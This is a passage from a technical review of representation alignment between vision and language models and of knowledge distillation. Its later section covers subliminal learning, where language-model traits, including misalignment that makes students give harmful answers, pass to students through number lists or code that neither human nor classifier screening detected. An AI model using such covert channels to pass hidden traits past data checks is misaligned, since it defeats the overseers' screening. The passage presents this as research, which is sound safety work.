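One direction of the proof is immediate, since T sends zero to zero. For the other, we choose a largest possible set of linearly independent v_i and define T to send each of them to its w_i. Every other v_i is a combination of these, and the same combination holds among the w_i, so T sends that v_i to its w_i too. An analogy is a linear relation of this kind, so if it holds in the first model and fails in the second, no exact linear map exists from the first to the second.

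The VisLingA dataset tests this with 15,455 analogies among 746 concepts, with about five to ten pictures per concept. For an analogy of the form "A is to B as C is to D", an encoder succeeds if D is among the ten concepts nearest to B − A + C. Text encoders succeeded more than 75% of the time and vision encoders less than 45%, compared with about 1% by chance. Many of the concepts are countries, cities or abstract words such as "unreasonable", so the test also measures how well a few pictures can represent something that has no typical appearance.

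Gideoni and colleagues' result rules out only linear maps from text to images, although they conclude that no linear map can preserve the concepts. In the small example, a linear map from images to text does exist: keeping only the first coordinate turns the second model's points back into 1, 2, 3 and 4. Real analogies are also only approximate, so a linear map from text to images can still exist. But if the text vectors miss an analogy by a small distance d and the image vectors miss it by a larger distance D, the map has to stretch that error by a factor of D/d, which makes it very sensitive to small errors in its input.

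They also compared cosine similarities directly, because a rotation would preserve them. Across COCO, the typical difference between an image encoder's similarities and a text encoder's was 3.3 times that between two text encoders. The difference between DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder was 10.9 times that baseline, although both take images. Any overall shift in similarities also increases this measure, including the shift caused by CLIP's narrow cone of embeddings, so it provides only weak evidence of a difference between modalities.

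### A concept that both halves know

A *vision-language model* usually consists of a vision encoder, a language model and an adapter that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use. Gideoni and colleagues predicted that such a model would fail on a concept missing from its paired training data, even if the encoder and the language model had each already learned it.

The researchers removed the pairs showing or mentioning certain objects, such as zebras, pizzas and umbrellas, and trained the models on the remaining pairs as usual. The vision encoders were ImageNet classifiers that recognised all of these objects, and the language model in the largest version could still answer questions about them. The table shows how often the finished models detected the excluded objects in photographs.

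| Model | Objects removed, per cent | All pairs, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, 210 million parameters | 3.8 | 81.0 |
| Captioning, 210 million | 1.2 | 84.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | 21.5 | 87.3 |

The large model's mistakes show that it received some information about the pictures. It described a pizza as a "round pie with a crust" and a zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe". More powerful adapters did not help the small captioning model, whose detection rate stayed at about 2%. LLaVA's higher rate may be partly due to pictures the filter missed, since a stricter filter roughly halved it.

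The failure is clear, but it may have causes other than misalignment. The small models learned from COCO, which covers a limited range of objects, so the adapter may be poorly determined for other objects. Training also never rewarded the models for producing the missing words in response to a picture. Finally, the missing analogies do not rule out a mapping from images to text, which is the direction an adapter uses.

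In a second experiment, Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 LLaVA models with different vision encoders. Models whose encoders agreed more with the language model tended to do better on four benchmarks of known weaknesses, such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. On two tests of visual reasoning, the correlation was close to zero. They acknowledge that these correlations do not show that increasing agreement reduces the failures.

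### A proof for one kind of training

Balestriero and LeCun prove that separately trained models can agree exactly up to a rotation, under strong assumptions. Their theorem concerns *joint-embedding predictive architectures* (JEPAs), which learn to give similar embeddings to two "views" of the same thing. In the version they analyse most fully, the encoder f minimises the average of

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

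over pairs of views x and x′. The embeddings must have mean zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlation between coordinates. Without this constraint, the encoder could reach a loss of zero by giving every input the same embedding.

The proof has four steps:

1. The world has finitely many states z. Each state produces one image g_I(z) and one text g_T(z), and either is enough to identify the state.
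2. Both modalities treat the same pairs of states as views of each other, equally often.
3. Written as functions of z, the image encoder f_I(g_I(z)) and the text encoder f_T(g_T(z)) therefore minimise exactly the same loss.
4. If that loss has only one solution apart from rotations, then f_I(g_I(z)) = Q f_T(g_T(z)) for every state, with one rotation Q.

The last step requires feature k to be strictly more stable between views than feature k + 1, because the encoder keeps only the k most stable features. If "indoors or outdoors" and "day or night" tied for kth place, one encoder might keep the first and the other the second.

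When the two modalities pair up different states, a second theorem limits the damage. After the best rotation, the root-mean-square distance between the paired embeddings is at most

(2√2/δ) · ‖K_I − K_T‖,

where K_I and K_T are matrices recording which states each modality pairs, and δ is the gap in stability. A small gap makes the bound weak.

The choice of views is therefore crucial. Two captions of one image share the scene but not the wording, whereas two masked copies of one caption share both, so the encoder can use dimensions to represent wording that no photograph contains. Balestriero and LeCun argue that ordinary language models have a similar problem, because next-word prediction relates the beginning of a document to its continuation. The theorem does not cover next-word prediction, so they present this as a prediction to test.

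To test it, they trained three text encoders with 109 million parameters on the texts of 940 million web images. The table shows agreement with DINOv2 on the original Wikipedia test.

| Text model | Score |
|---|---|
| JEPA, different texts of one image | 0.184 |
| JEPA, masked copies of one text | 0.088 |
| Next-word prediction, same texts | 0.111 |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.124 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.151 |
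| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.154 |

The first JEPA scored higher than language models more than 600 times its size. Another run with a different training weight scored only 0.121, but the average including that run was still 0.168.

The comparison with large language models isn't entirely fair. An image captioner built on CLIP's vision encoder wrote two of the three texts for each image, so some information from image-text training reached the JEPA indirectly. In a smaller experiment without those captions, agreement was 0.060 instead of 0.107. Grouping texts by image is also a form of pairing. The comparison among the three small encoders is more reliable because they read the same texts. In smaller versions trained and tested on human-written captions from Flickr, the JEPA with different texts of one image again scored highest, at 0.232. The other two swapped ranks, with 0.132 for masked copies and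 0.122 for next-word prediction.

The fitted rotation shows how far real encoders are from the exact agreement the theorem describes. If the two 768-dimensional embeddings agreed exactly, about 1,000 pairs would have been more than enough to fit the rotation. Fitting it on 30,000 pairs instead of 1,000 raised the share of Flickr images matched to the right caption from 34.9% to 46.4%. For captioning, a rotation fitted on Flickr had a CIDEr score of 80.2 on COCO, compared with 63.5 for an unrestricted linear map, although the linear map did slightly better on Flickr itself.

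Higher agreement also made it easier to match images with captions without paired examples. Balestriero and LeCun applied an existing method that matches unpaired images and captions by the shapes of their point clouds. Using class names to classify CIFAR-10 pictures was then 86.0% accurate with the JEPA, 83.4% with Qwen3-8B and 25.5% with the small next-word model. On the harder ImageNet-100, the correct class was among the top five 64.4% of the time with the JEPA and 47.6% with Qwen3-8B.

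Multilingual language models also represent a sentence and its translation similarly, mostly in the middle layers, and more so when the languages are closely related. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a hierarchical structure that languages share despite their surface differences.

### Agreement about what changes the output

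All these studies compare how models represent inputs. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, instead compare which internal changes produce a given output. For each word t, they compute

v_t = Jᵀu_t,

where u_t holds the output weights for the word and J is the average derivative of the model's final state with respect to the state at an earlier layer. Adding v_t at that layer is, to a first approximation, the most efficient way to make the model produce the word. An image classifier has such a vector for each class. Together, a model's vectors form its *J-space*.

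Murphy and Brostow compared 23 language models with 19 ImageNet classifiers that had never seen text. For each pair, they fitted a rotation on almost 600 class names and tested it on 120 others. Adding a language model's rotated vector to a classifier's activations raised the score of the intended class, relative to the others, by 3.1 on a logarithmic scale. The classifier's own vector raised it by 13.5, so the transferred vector was 23% as effective. Transfer from classifiers to language models was 20% as effective. All 437 pairs showed some transfer in both directions, while rotations fitted on shuffled names had almost no effect.

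An unrestricted linear map did only slightly better, at 27% and 23%, so a rotation captures most of what a linear map can transfer here. But the effect is weaker than these percentages suggest, because a rise of 3.1 multiplies the odds by about 22, whereas a rise of 13.5 multiplies them by about 700,000. Two-thirds of the rise also went to closely related classes. The intended class rose more than all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. As in the experiments with large pools, the models agree better on the general category than on the exact one.

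The classifiers also benefited indirectly from language. They were not trained on text, but people had sorted their training images into classes named by nouns. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which were trained without labels, showed no such agreement in J-space, even with classifiers trained on top. They scored lower than networks with randomised layers (0.140 against 0.174).

### Which conflicts come from the measures

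Some of the dispute is about statistics. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued in February that larger models agree more about local neighbourhoods, but not about global structure. They corrected each score s for chance:

s_cal = max(s − c, 0) / (s_max − c),

where c is a high score for randomly shuffled pairs and s_max is the highest possible score. After this correction, CKA largely stopped rising with model size, while the nearest-neighbour score kept rising.

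*From Plato to Aristotle* shows that the correction itself can remove the trend in CKA. The scores were maxima over all pairs of layers, and the maximum that chance can produce grows with the number of dimensions a model effectively uses. Among the LLaMA-1 models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. With the layer fixed in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its direction. It is therefore still unclear whether global agreement grows with model size.

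Another group had reported global agreement using minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks that connect all the items. *From Plato to Aristotle* finds that about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language models' trees join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly captures local agreement.

The fall in scores in large pools is also partly due to the measure, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a pool of millions than in a pool of a thousand. Both the April study and *From Plato to Aristotle* find that agreement stays nearly stable when the number of neighbours grows with the pool. Still, vision and language models do disagree more about close neighbours than models of the same modality, which kept most of their agreement in the same larger pools.

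The April and November results on model strength are also compatible, because agreement can rise across the whole range of models and still level off among the strongest. Herbst and colleagues correlated agreement with strength across old and new models together, while the April study tested whether the strongest models continue an earlier trend. Repeating the April test with DOCCI captions would show whether poor captions cause the levelling off.

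Researchers still disagree about why the gap exists. Gideoni and colleagues attribute it to the data, because captions leave out information that even a larger model cannot recover. For example, a caption that calls a picture "green" does not give the shade. Balestriero and LeCun attribute much of the gap to the training objective, and their results with a small encoder suggest that the objective can matter more than size. But their theorem assumes that every caption fully identifies its scene, so it does not account for missing information. Changing the data or the objective has not come close to closing the gap so far. Balestriero and LeCun's best encoder scores 0.184 with DINOv2 on the Wikipedia test, while Herbst and colleagues found a score of 0.538 between two vision models.

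## Different resolutions, views and training images

Researchers often give the teacher and student different images, even when both models can accept the same one. The student may receive a smaller copy of the teacher's image, a different crop of it, or a picture from an unrelated collection. These differences are easier to control than the one between a photograph and its caption, so they show more clearly how much the two inputs need to have in common.

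### Why the same crop helps

The main argument for identical inputs dates from 2021. Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, distilled a large image classifier into a ResNet-50 that needs about a tenth of the computation. The student trained only on the teacher's class probabilities, without labels. They compared four ways of preparing each photograph:

- **Fixed teacher:** the teacher processes each photograph once, for example as a central crop, while the student receives a new random crop every time.
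- **Independent crops:** each model receives its own random crop.
- **Consistent teaching:** both models receive the same random crop.
- **Function matching:** both receive the same crop, blended with another picture in random proportions (a technique called *mixup*).

On a set of 1,020 flower photographs, students trained with a fixed teacher or independent crops levelled off at lower accuracy than the others, and function matching did best. The ImageNet comparison left out independent crops. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent after different numbers of passes through the data. It comes from the supplement to the conference version, Beyer (2022).

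| Method | 30 passes | 300 | 1,200 | 9,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed teacher | 73.8 | 77.8 | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| Consistent teaching | 75.0 | 80.1 | 81.2 | 81.8 |
| Function matching | 73.9 | 80.3 | 81.5 | 82.3 |

The teacher's own accuracy was 83.0%. The best ResNet-50 trained on labels reached 78.2%, so the fixed teacher was no better than labels.

Mismatched crops may not explain the whole gap of almost five points, because a fixed teacher also provides only one target per photograph. On the flower photographs, students with a fixed teacher had a much lower training loss than the others but did worse on new photographs, so they had probably memorised the targets. Independent crops test the effect of mismatch more cleanly, since the teacher's target changes every time, and students trained with them also did worse.

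A short calculation shows why. Suppose the student's input stays the same while the teacher's output p_T varies with its own crop, and let p̄ be the average of those outputs. For any student output q,

E[KL(p_T ‖ q)] = E[KL(p_T ‖ p̄)] + KL(p̄ ‖ q).

Only the last term depends on q, so the loss is lowest when the student outputs the average p̄. For a photograph with a dog on the left and a cat on the right, the teacher might give "dog" a probability of 0.9 from the left half and 0.1 from the right half. If the student receives the left half and the teacher receives either half at random, the student learns to output 0.5. If both receive the left half, it learns to output 0.9. In the mismatched case, the first term is 0.37 nats, and training the student cannot reduce it.

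### Precomputed teacher features

Storing a large teacher's outputs saves the computation needed to run it on every new crop. In *DIME-FM*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues stored CLIP's features for all their images and trained a smaller student to match them. They reported no problems from randomly cropping and flipping the student's images, but stronger random distortions harmed the distillation. They argue that these distortions moved the student's features too far from the stored ones. That fits the calculation above, but they give no figures. They also do not compare this with a teacher that receives the distorted images too, so the distortions might have been harmful even with such a teacher.

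Storing features does not have to cause a mismatch if the student later receives the same crops, as in MobileCLIP2.

Language models normally train without crops or distortions, so teacher and student already get the same input. But the other half of Beyer and colleagues' recipe, very long training, did not give language models the same benefit in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). With enough text, distillation from the best-chosen teacher only matched ordinary training, and distillation from other teachers did worse. The results may differ because the image students went through the same photographs thousands of times, which made training on labels overfit.

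### The inputs do not have to be identical

The calculation requires only that the student's input determine the teacher's output. Beyer and colleagues' tests at different resolutions support this weaker condition. They cropped each photograph once and then resized the crop separately for each model. A student that received 160-pixel images, with about half as many pixels as its teacher's 224-pixel images, reached 80.5% accuracy on ImageNet. A teacher that received 384-pixel images raised the accuracy of a 224-pixel student from 82.3% to 82.6%.

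The condition also applies in only one direction. A student can receive more detail than its teacher without creating uncertainty about the target, because it can learn to ignore the extra detail.

Giving the student and teacher identical crops can even be a disadvantage. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) describes an image encoder trained to imitate several teachers at once. Image encoders often add patterns to their features that depend on a patch's position rather than its content. SigLIP2, for instance, leaves "holes" along the border of its feature maps. When the student receives the same crop as the teacher, it learns to copy these faults.

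Ranzinger and colleagues therefore shift the student's crop and each teacher's crop independently, by whole patches. The loss is

L = (1/|Ω|) Σ_{u∈Ω} ‖x_u − y_u‖²,

where Ω is the set of places in the picture that both crops contain, and x_u and y_u are the student's and teacher's features for place u. The student cannot tell where a patch lies in the teacher's crop, so it learns the average over positions. This is the same averaging that confused the dog with the cat, but here it removes noise. It may also remove some useful information, since a patch's features depend on its surroundings and the two crops have different surroundings. The new loss arrived together with new teachers, so C-RADIOv4's higher scores do not show how much the shifts contributed.

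Other recent methods deliberately give the student less information than the teacher. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) gives whole images to the teacher and the smaller students, but masks half the area of each image for the two largest students, which have to infer the rest. *Splat and Distill* (2026) passes the teacher's features through a 3D reconstruction of the scene and projects them into the student's viewpoint, so the student has to infer 3D structure from one picture.

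### Detail that a small image does not contain

Shrinking an image by a factor of four per side replaces every 16 pixels with one. A surface with black and white stripes one pixel wide then becomes the same grey as a plain grey surface, so the student cannot tell them apart. With a squared loss, the student's best output is the average of the teacher's outputs over all the full-size images that shrink to the same small one. No student, whatever its size, can avoid the error from the variance around that average.

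A student can still recover lost detail that is predictable from what remains in the small image. For example, it may place the outline of a car more precisely than the image shows it, because cars have regular shapes. But it cannot read a number plate once different digits produce the same few grey pixels.

*Another BRIXEL in the Wall* (2025) describes a student that attempts this kind of recovery from an image shrunk by a factor of four per side. An added refiner network reconstructs the detailed feature map that the teacher computes from the full-size image. An extra loss compares the fine-scale variation in the two feature maps. This discourages the blurred average that a squared loss tends to produce, but a sharper feature map is not necessarily more accurate.

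The 160-pixel student's classification accuracy was only 1.8 points lower than the 224-pixel student's. Some of that gap may come from the 160-pixel student doing half as much computation rather than from missing detail. Lower resolution is likely to reduce accuracy more on tasks that need an answer for every pixel.

Some losses also discard detail. *Rethinking Resolution in the Context of Efficient Video Recognition* (2022) found that matching only class scores loses useful information about where and when things happen. *UltraViT* (2026) rearranges the teacher's features and compares them with the student's patch by patch, because shrinking the teacher's feature map to the student's size would discard fine detail before the student could learn it. It also passes both models' features through the teacher's frozen pooling layer, which in effect trains the student to work with a copied head.

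A student's output can lack detail even when its input contains it. In *Distilling Latent Manifolds* (2026), a small encoder learned to compress images like a teacher 17 times its size. The reconstructed images had the right layout and colours but lacked fine detail. Enlarging the input images by a factor of 1.5 before encoding made the reconstructions more detailed than the teacher's. Enlarging an image adds no information, so the original input must have contained the detail that the student failed to encode.

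### RADIO: features that changed with resolution

C-RADIOv4 belongs to the RADIO family of encoders. The original version, AM-RADIO, learned from CLIP models, DINOv2 and SAM, which outlines objects. A small adapter for each of these teachers converts AM-RADIO's features into that teacher's.

Because the teachers worked at different resolutions, the student's features changed unexpectedly with image size. *RADIOv2.5* (Heinrich, Ranzinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the student learned from CLIP and DINOv2 on 432-pixel images and from SAM on 1,024-pixel images. Up to about 512 pixels, its features resembled DINOv2's and represented meaning and depth. On larger images, they resembled SAM's, with sharp outlines and uniform interiors, and the student became much less accurate at classifying images using class sentences.

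This "mode switching" was a good solution to the training task because image size indicated which teachers the student had to match, and nothing in training rewarded the student for keeping CLIP's information in large images.

Heinrich and colleagues corrected this by training the student to match every teacher at every resolution. CLIP accepts only small images, so they gave it a small copy of each picture and the student a large one, then shrank the student's feature map to the size of CLIP's. SAM needs 1,024-pixel images, so they combined several small pictures into one mosaic, such as four 432-pixel pictures with some padding, and then cut SAM's feature map into pieces.

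In a test with a smaller student, training at several resolutions raised accuracy with class sentences from 78.4% to 81.2%. It also raised the score of a language model connected to the encoder from 24.2 to 34.0 on DocVQA, a test of answering questions about documents, where reading small print matters. A measure of how much the features vary with image size was 0.36 for AM-RADIO, 0.10 for the finished RADIOv2.5 model of the same size, and 0.13 for DINOv2.

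The teachers' features also differ in scale. SAM's have by far the largest variance, so they dominated the loss. The student's squared error on one CLIP teacher's features was initially 87% of their variance, hardly better than always predicting the mean. Scaling each teacher's features to equal variance reduced this error to 41% but raised SAM's from 14% to 19%.

C-RADIOv4, from January 2026, replaces the teachers with SigLIP2, DINOv3 and SAM3, and trains at ten image sizes from 128 to 1,152 pixels. The larger version has 631 million parameters. On ADE20k, a test of labelling every pixel, its score rises from 55.2 at 512 pixels to 57.7 at 1,536 pixels, a size it never trained on. DINOv3, with more than ten times as many parameters, scores 55.9 and 57.8 at the same sizes.

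Ranzinger and colleagues also tested whether the student could replace SAM3's encoder while the rest of SAM3 stayed unchanged. The combination worked, but its average score for outlining objects named in words was 44.7, compared with 54.1 for the original SAM3. The gap varied with the kind of picture. It was only 1.4 points on one subset dominated by natural images, but 15.2 points on another called "wiki_common".

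Imitating several teachers does have benefits. *SigLino* (2025), which uses a similar method, compared one teacher with two on RefCOCO, where the task is to outline the object a phrase describes. The student scored 54.7 with both SigLIP2 and DINOv3 as teachers, 45.1 with DINOv3 alone and 40.7 with SigLIP2 alone.

Features that are stable across resolutions can still change in later training. *RADIO1D* (2026) reports that C-RADIOv4's features initially resemble DINOv3's but come to resemble SigLIP2's after fine-tuning inside a vision-language model.

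*RADIOlogy* (2026) compares C-RADIOv4 with its real teachers at finding defects and other anomalies. The difference was marginal for industrial images but significant for medical ones. The paper's hypothesis is that compressing several teachers into one space harms generalisation to unfamiliar images. The student may also have received too few medical images during distillation to learn how its teachers respond to them.

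### Distilling on unrelated pictures

The pictures used for distillation do not have to show what the teacher was trained to recognise. Beyer and colleagues trained a student to classify 37 breeds of cats and dogs using only photographs of food, labelled with the teacher's breed probabilities. The student reached roughly 30% accuracy, compared with about 3% for guessing.

Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, went further and used a single picture of a busy city street. They cut it into many crops, rotated and recoloured them, and gave the same crops to teacher and student. The teacher, a ResNet-18, was 69.5% accurate on ImageNet. A much larger student that started from random weights reached 69.0%, although the picture contains almost none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 student reached 66.2%.

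Accuracy depended heavily on the picture's content. After 30 passes, a ResNet-50 student had reached 52.2% with the city picture, 40.0% with a picture of a bridge and 0.1%, which is chance level, with random noise. When the same ResNet-50 teacher was used, crops of 1,000 ImageNet photographs gave 50.9% after 50 passes and crops of the city picture gave 45.6%. Asano and Saeed also report a comparison in which the city crops worked better, but those two runs had different teachers.

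Frank and Davis (2024) made a broader comparison in *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?* They distilled ResNet-50 teachers into randomly initialised ResNet-18 students, using up to 50,000 images from each source. The table shows the students' accuracy in per cent. The shaders are abstract patterns drawn by short computer programs, and the ImageNet column uses only classes absent from the teacher's task.

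| Teacher's task | Original images | ImageNet, other classes | Food | Shaders | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.0 | 94.7 | 93.2 | 94.0 | 69.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 67.1 | 59.4 | 40.1 | 56.9 | 5.4 |
| Pets | 86.8 | 85.0 | 60.9 | 72.6 | 3.4 |
| EuroSAT | 98.6 | 98.6 | 97.6 | 98.5 | 54.6 |

Abstract patterns therefore often worked better than real photographs of food. Noise worked badly, although it can transfer behaviour between models that start from the same weights.

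Frank and Davis explain the differences partly by how evenly the teacher's answers cover its classes. If p_i is the share of pictures that the teacher assigns to class i out of C classes, the measure is

−Σ p_i log p_i / log C,

which is 1 when all classes are equally common and 0 when the teacher always gives the same answer. For the CIFAR-10 teacher, shaders scored 0.94 and photographs of aircraft 0.12. The aircraft student reached only 11.4%, about chance level. When Frank and Davis slightly altered the aircraft pictures to push the teacher's answers towards other classes, accuracy rose to 88.1%. Nayak (2020), in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, had already found that unrelated pictures work surprisingly well when the teacher's answers are balanced across classes.

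Balance alone is not enough. For the pets teacher, food photographs scored lower on balance than pictures of simple coloured shapes (0.54 against 0.67) but produced a much better student (60.9% against 42.2%). Training images also need enough variety to show how the teacher behaves within each class. With shaders, removing mixup and all other augmentation cut the CIFAR-10 student's accuracy from 94.0% to 31.8%.

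These experiments measure average accuracy on ordinary test images, so they do not show whether a student also acquires behaviour that only unusual inputs trigger.

Stronger teachers are harder to copy this way. Asano and Saeed's ResNet-50 student reached 66.2% with a ResNet-18 teacher but only 55.5% with a ResNet-50 teacher. In Frank and Davis's tests on Tiny ImageNet, replacing the ResNet-50 teacher with a more modern network raised the teacher's accuracy from 65.7% to 89.2% but lowered that of the student trained on shaders from 56.9% to 37.5%. Longer training helps. Tripling it raised accuracy by more than seven points for students of another modern teacher on CIFAR-10 and Pets.

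## Transfer through data unrelated to the behaviour

Random noise was a poor substitute for photographs in Frank and Davis's experiments, where every student started from its own random weights. A student that starts from its teacher's initial weights can learn much more from noise. It can even acquire a behaviour with no apparent connection to the inputs and outputs it trained on.

### A preference passed on in numbers

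In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a *system prompt*, a standing instruction placed before the user's request, to make a language model express a love of owls. They asked this model, the teacher, to continue lists of numbers and discarded every reply that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining replies, without the system prompt. When asked about its favourite animal, the student named the owl much more often than it had before fine-tuning. They call this effect subliminal learning.

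*Nature* published a later version of the work in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), GPT-4.1 students mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher without a favourite. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. Numbers from a misaligned teacher made students give harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666.

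Cloud and colleagues searched the data for traces of the traits, by hand and with language models as classifiers, but neither method found them reliably. The transfer depended on the base model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because both come from the same checkpoint.

### A digit classifier trained on noise

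The effect also occurs in a network small enough to analyse. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, used a network with two hidden layers and 13 outputs. Ten outputs stand for the digits, and the other three have no assigned meaning. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make two copies of a randomly initialised network.
2. Train one copy, the teacher, to classify MNIST digits with its ten digit outputs.
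3. Give both copies images of random noise, and train the student to match the teacher's three spare outputs.
4. Test the student's digit outputs on real digits.

The student classified 54.3% of the digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, although it had trained on no digits, labels or digit outputs. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran a similar experiment 100 times. Accuracy averaged 55.3% and ranged from 26% to 76% across runs.

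### Why the student moves towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues prove that one small enough gradient descent step on any teacher output moves the student towards the teacher, if both started from the same weights. The core of the proof is short when the loss is the squared difference between outputs.

Let θ₀ be the common initial weights and Δ_T the small change that training made to the teacher's weights. Let J be the *Jacobian* of the outputs that the student has to match, which is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights, at θ₀ and for input x. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs for x have changed by JΔ_T. The student still has the old outputs, so the gradient of its loss is −JᵀJΔ_T. With learning rate η, its step is

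Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T.

The inner product of the two changes is therefore

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

For any input x, the student cannot move in a direction opposed to the teacher's change. If that change was one gradient step on some task, the student's loss on that task cannot increase, to first order.

Suppose there are two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2) and Δ_T = (3, −1). The teacher's output rises by 3 − 2 = 1. With η = 0.1, the student's step is (0.1, 0.2). Its second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the inner product of the two steps is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is positive.

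The inner product is zero if JΔ_T is zero, that is, if the teacher's change does not affect the matched outputs. In the digit experiment, one noise image provides only three equations about 670,208 weights, so the student needs many images. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, show that the number of spare outputs limits how many directions in the last hidden layer can carry the signal. In Chauhan and Shah's experiments, accuracy levelled off at about 92.6% once there were half as many spare outputs as hidden units. Li and colleagues also explain that noise is a useful input because it activates the network in many directions, while structured images may vary in only a few that may have little to do with digits.

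### What common weights do not guarantee

The theorem covers only one step from the common starting point. Kitkana and Arora studied later steps by comparing the gradient for matching the spare outputs with the gradient for classifying digits. The two gradients pointed in slightly similar directions on 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075. When the researchers removed this common component at every step, the student's accuracy on digits fell from 55.3% to 10.1%, but the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before. Transfer in this experiment therefore depended on a very weak alignment that persisted over many steps.

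The choice of outputs matters too. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained networks to classify both digits and clothing, then retrained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the network as it was before this retraining and learned only from the teacher's digit outputs on ordinary digits. They calculate the part of the teacher's change that these outputs reveal as

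Δ_visible = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹ J Δ_T,

where λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. They then measure how much of the movement towards the trouser–sandal error this visible part retains.

Two convolutional networks retained almost nothing, and their students did not acquire the error. A narrow fully connected network retained about 11%, and its student made the error 41% as often as the teacher. A quantum neural network retained 73%, and its student made the error 95% as often. Shared initial weights are therefore not enough for transfer if the behaviour does not affect the outputs that the student copies.

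### Why the argument does not extend to two modalities

Neither Cloud and colleagues nor the later analyses described here extend the theorem to two modalities, so the following calculation is new. Suppose the teacher receives a caption x_T and the student receives the matching photograph x_S. Their Jacobians are J_T and J_S, and d is the difference between their outputs before the teacher learned the behaviour. The student's step becomes

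Δ_S = η J_Sᵀ (J_T Δ_T + d).

If one network processes both inputs, the inner product is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η (J_S Δ_T) · (J_T Δ_T + d),

which can be negative. In the example with two weights, let J_S = (1, 2) as before, but let J_T = (1, 4) and d = 0. The teacher's change (3, −1) now lowers its output by 1, so the student's step is (−0.1, −0.2). The inner product is −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, and the student moves away from the teacher.

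If the two inputs go through different networks, the inner product has no useful meaning, because Δ_T and Δ_S describe changes to different sets of weights. The theorem therefore does not apply to CLIP's two encoders. A head can still transfer between them because contrastive training made their embeddings similar, which does not require their weights to change together.

One could still test whether a particular training step Δ_S helps. If g_S is the gradient of the student's loss on the behaviour, the step changes that loss by about g_S · Δ_S. Paired data can make this product negative on average, which lowers the loss, but the algebra does not guarantee it.

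### How far the teacher can move

Chauhan and Shah tested how much the digit teacher can change before the student stops learning from it. They varied the teacher's learning rate, which determines how far its weights move, and kept the student's training the same. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.9 | 56.8 |
| 0.0003 | 94.3 | 54.3 |
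| 0.001 | 96.2 | 49.9 |
| 0.003 | 96.6 | 27.5 |
| 0.01 | 94.8 | 10.4 |

The teacher in the last row classifies as well as the others, but its student performs at chance. This fits the local argument, which assumes a small Δ_T.

Freezing parts of the student helps show where the transfer happens. With the first layer frozen, the student's accuracy fell from 42.3% to 15.2%. With the output layer frozen, it fell only to 38.2%, which is within the variation between runs. So the student has to change how it processes the input, but it can keep its initial output layer. Replacing the whole output layer with new random weights reduced accuracy to chance. The student never trains its digit outputs, so they work only if they resemble the teacher's.

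In another test, the student had to match the average output of several teachers, and each additional teacher started from its own random weights. The student's accuracy fell from 64.3% with one teacher to 34.8% with two and 19.8% with five. A possible explanation, based on the extended formula, is that the additional teachers' outputs differ from the student's for reasons unrelated to digits, which adds a large d that pulls the student in arbitrary directions.

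Chauhan and Shah conclude that aligned representations matter more than the amount of information in the teacher's outputs. The averaged outputs contained about 1.8 to 2.0 bits of information about the digit, regardless of the number of teachers. But they measured this on real digits, while the student received only noise, so it only indirectly measures what the student could have learned. Baseline accuracy also varied between experiments (54.3%, 42.3% and 64.3%), which they attribute to different random seeds, so accuracies are comparable only within an experiment.

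In their most direct test of alignment, they shifted the teacher's initial weights away from the student's in 16 steps. Across these steps, CKA between the hidden representations correlated at 0.98 with the student's accuracy. But the shift lowered both, so the correlation alone does not show that CKA determines transfer.

CKA does not provide a threshold for transfer either. In this sweep, transfer had fallen by about half at a CKA of 0.85 and disappeared below about 0.70. In the learning-rate sweep, it had already collapsed at a CKA of 0.89. The same score can accompany substantial transfer or none, depending on how the teacher and student came to differ. CKA ignores rotations, but a copied head is sensitive to them, which makes this less surprising.

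### What a language model's student learns

Unlike the digit experiment, the owl experiment uses a system prompt, which does not change the teacher's weights. Δ_T is therefore zero, and the theorem does not apply directly.

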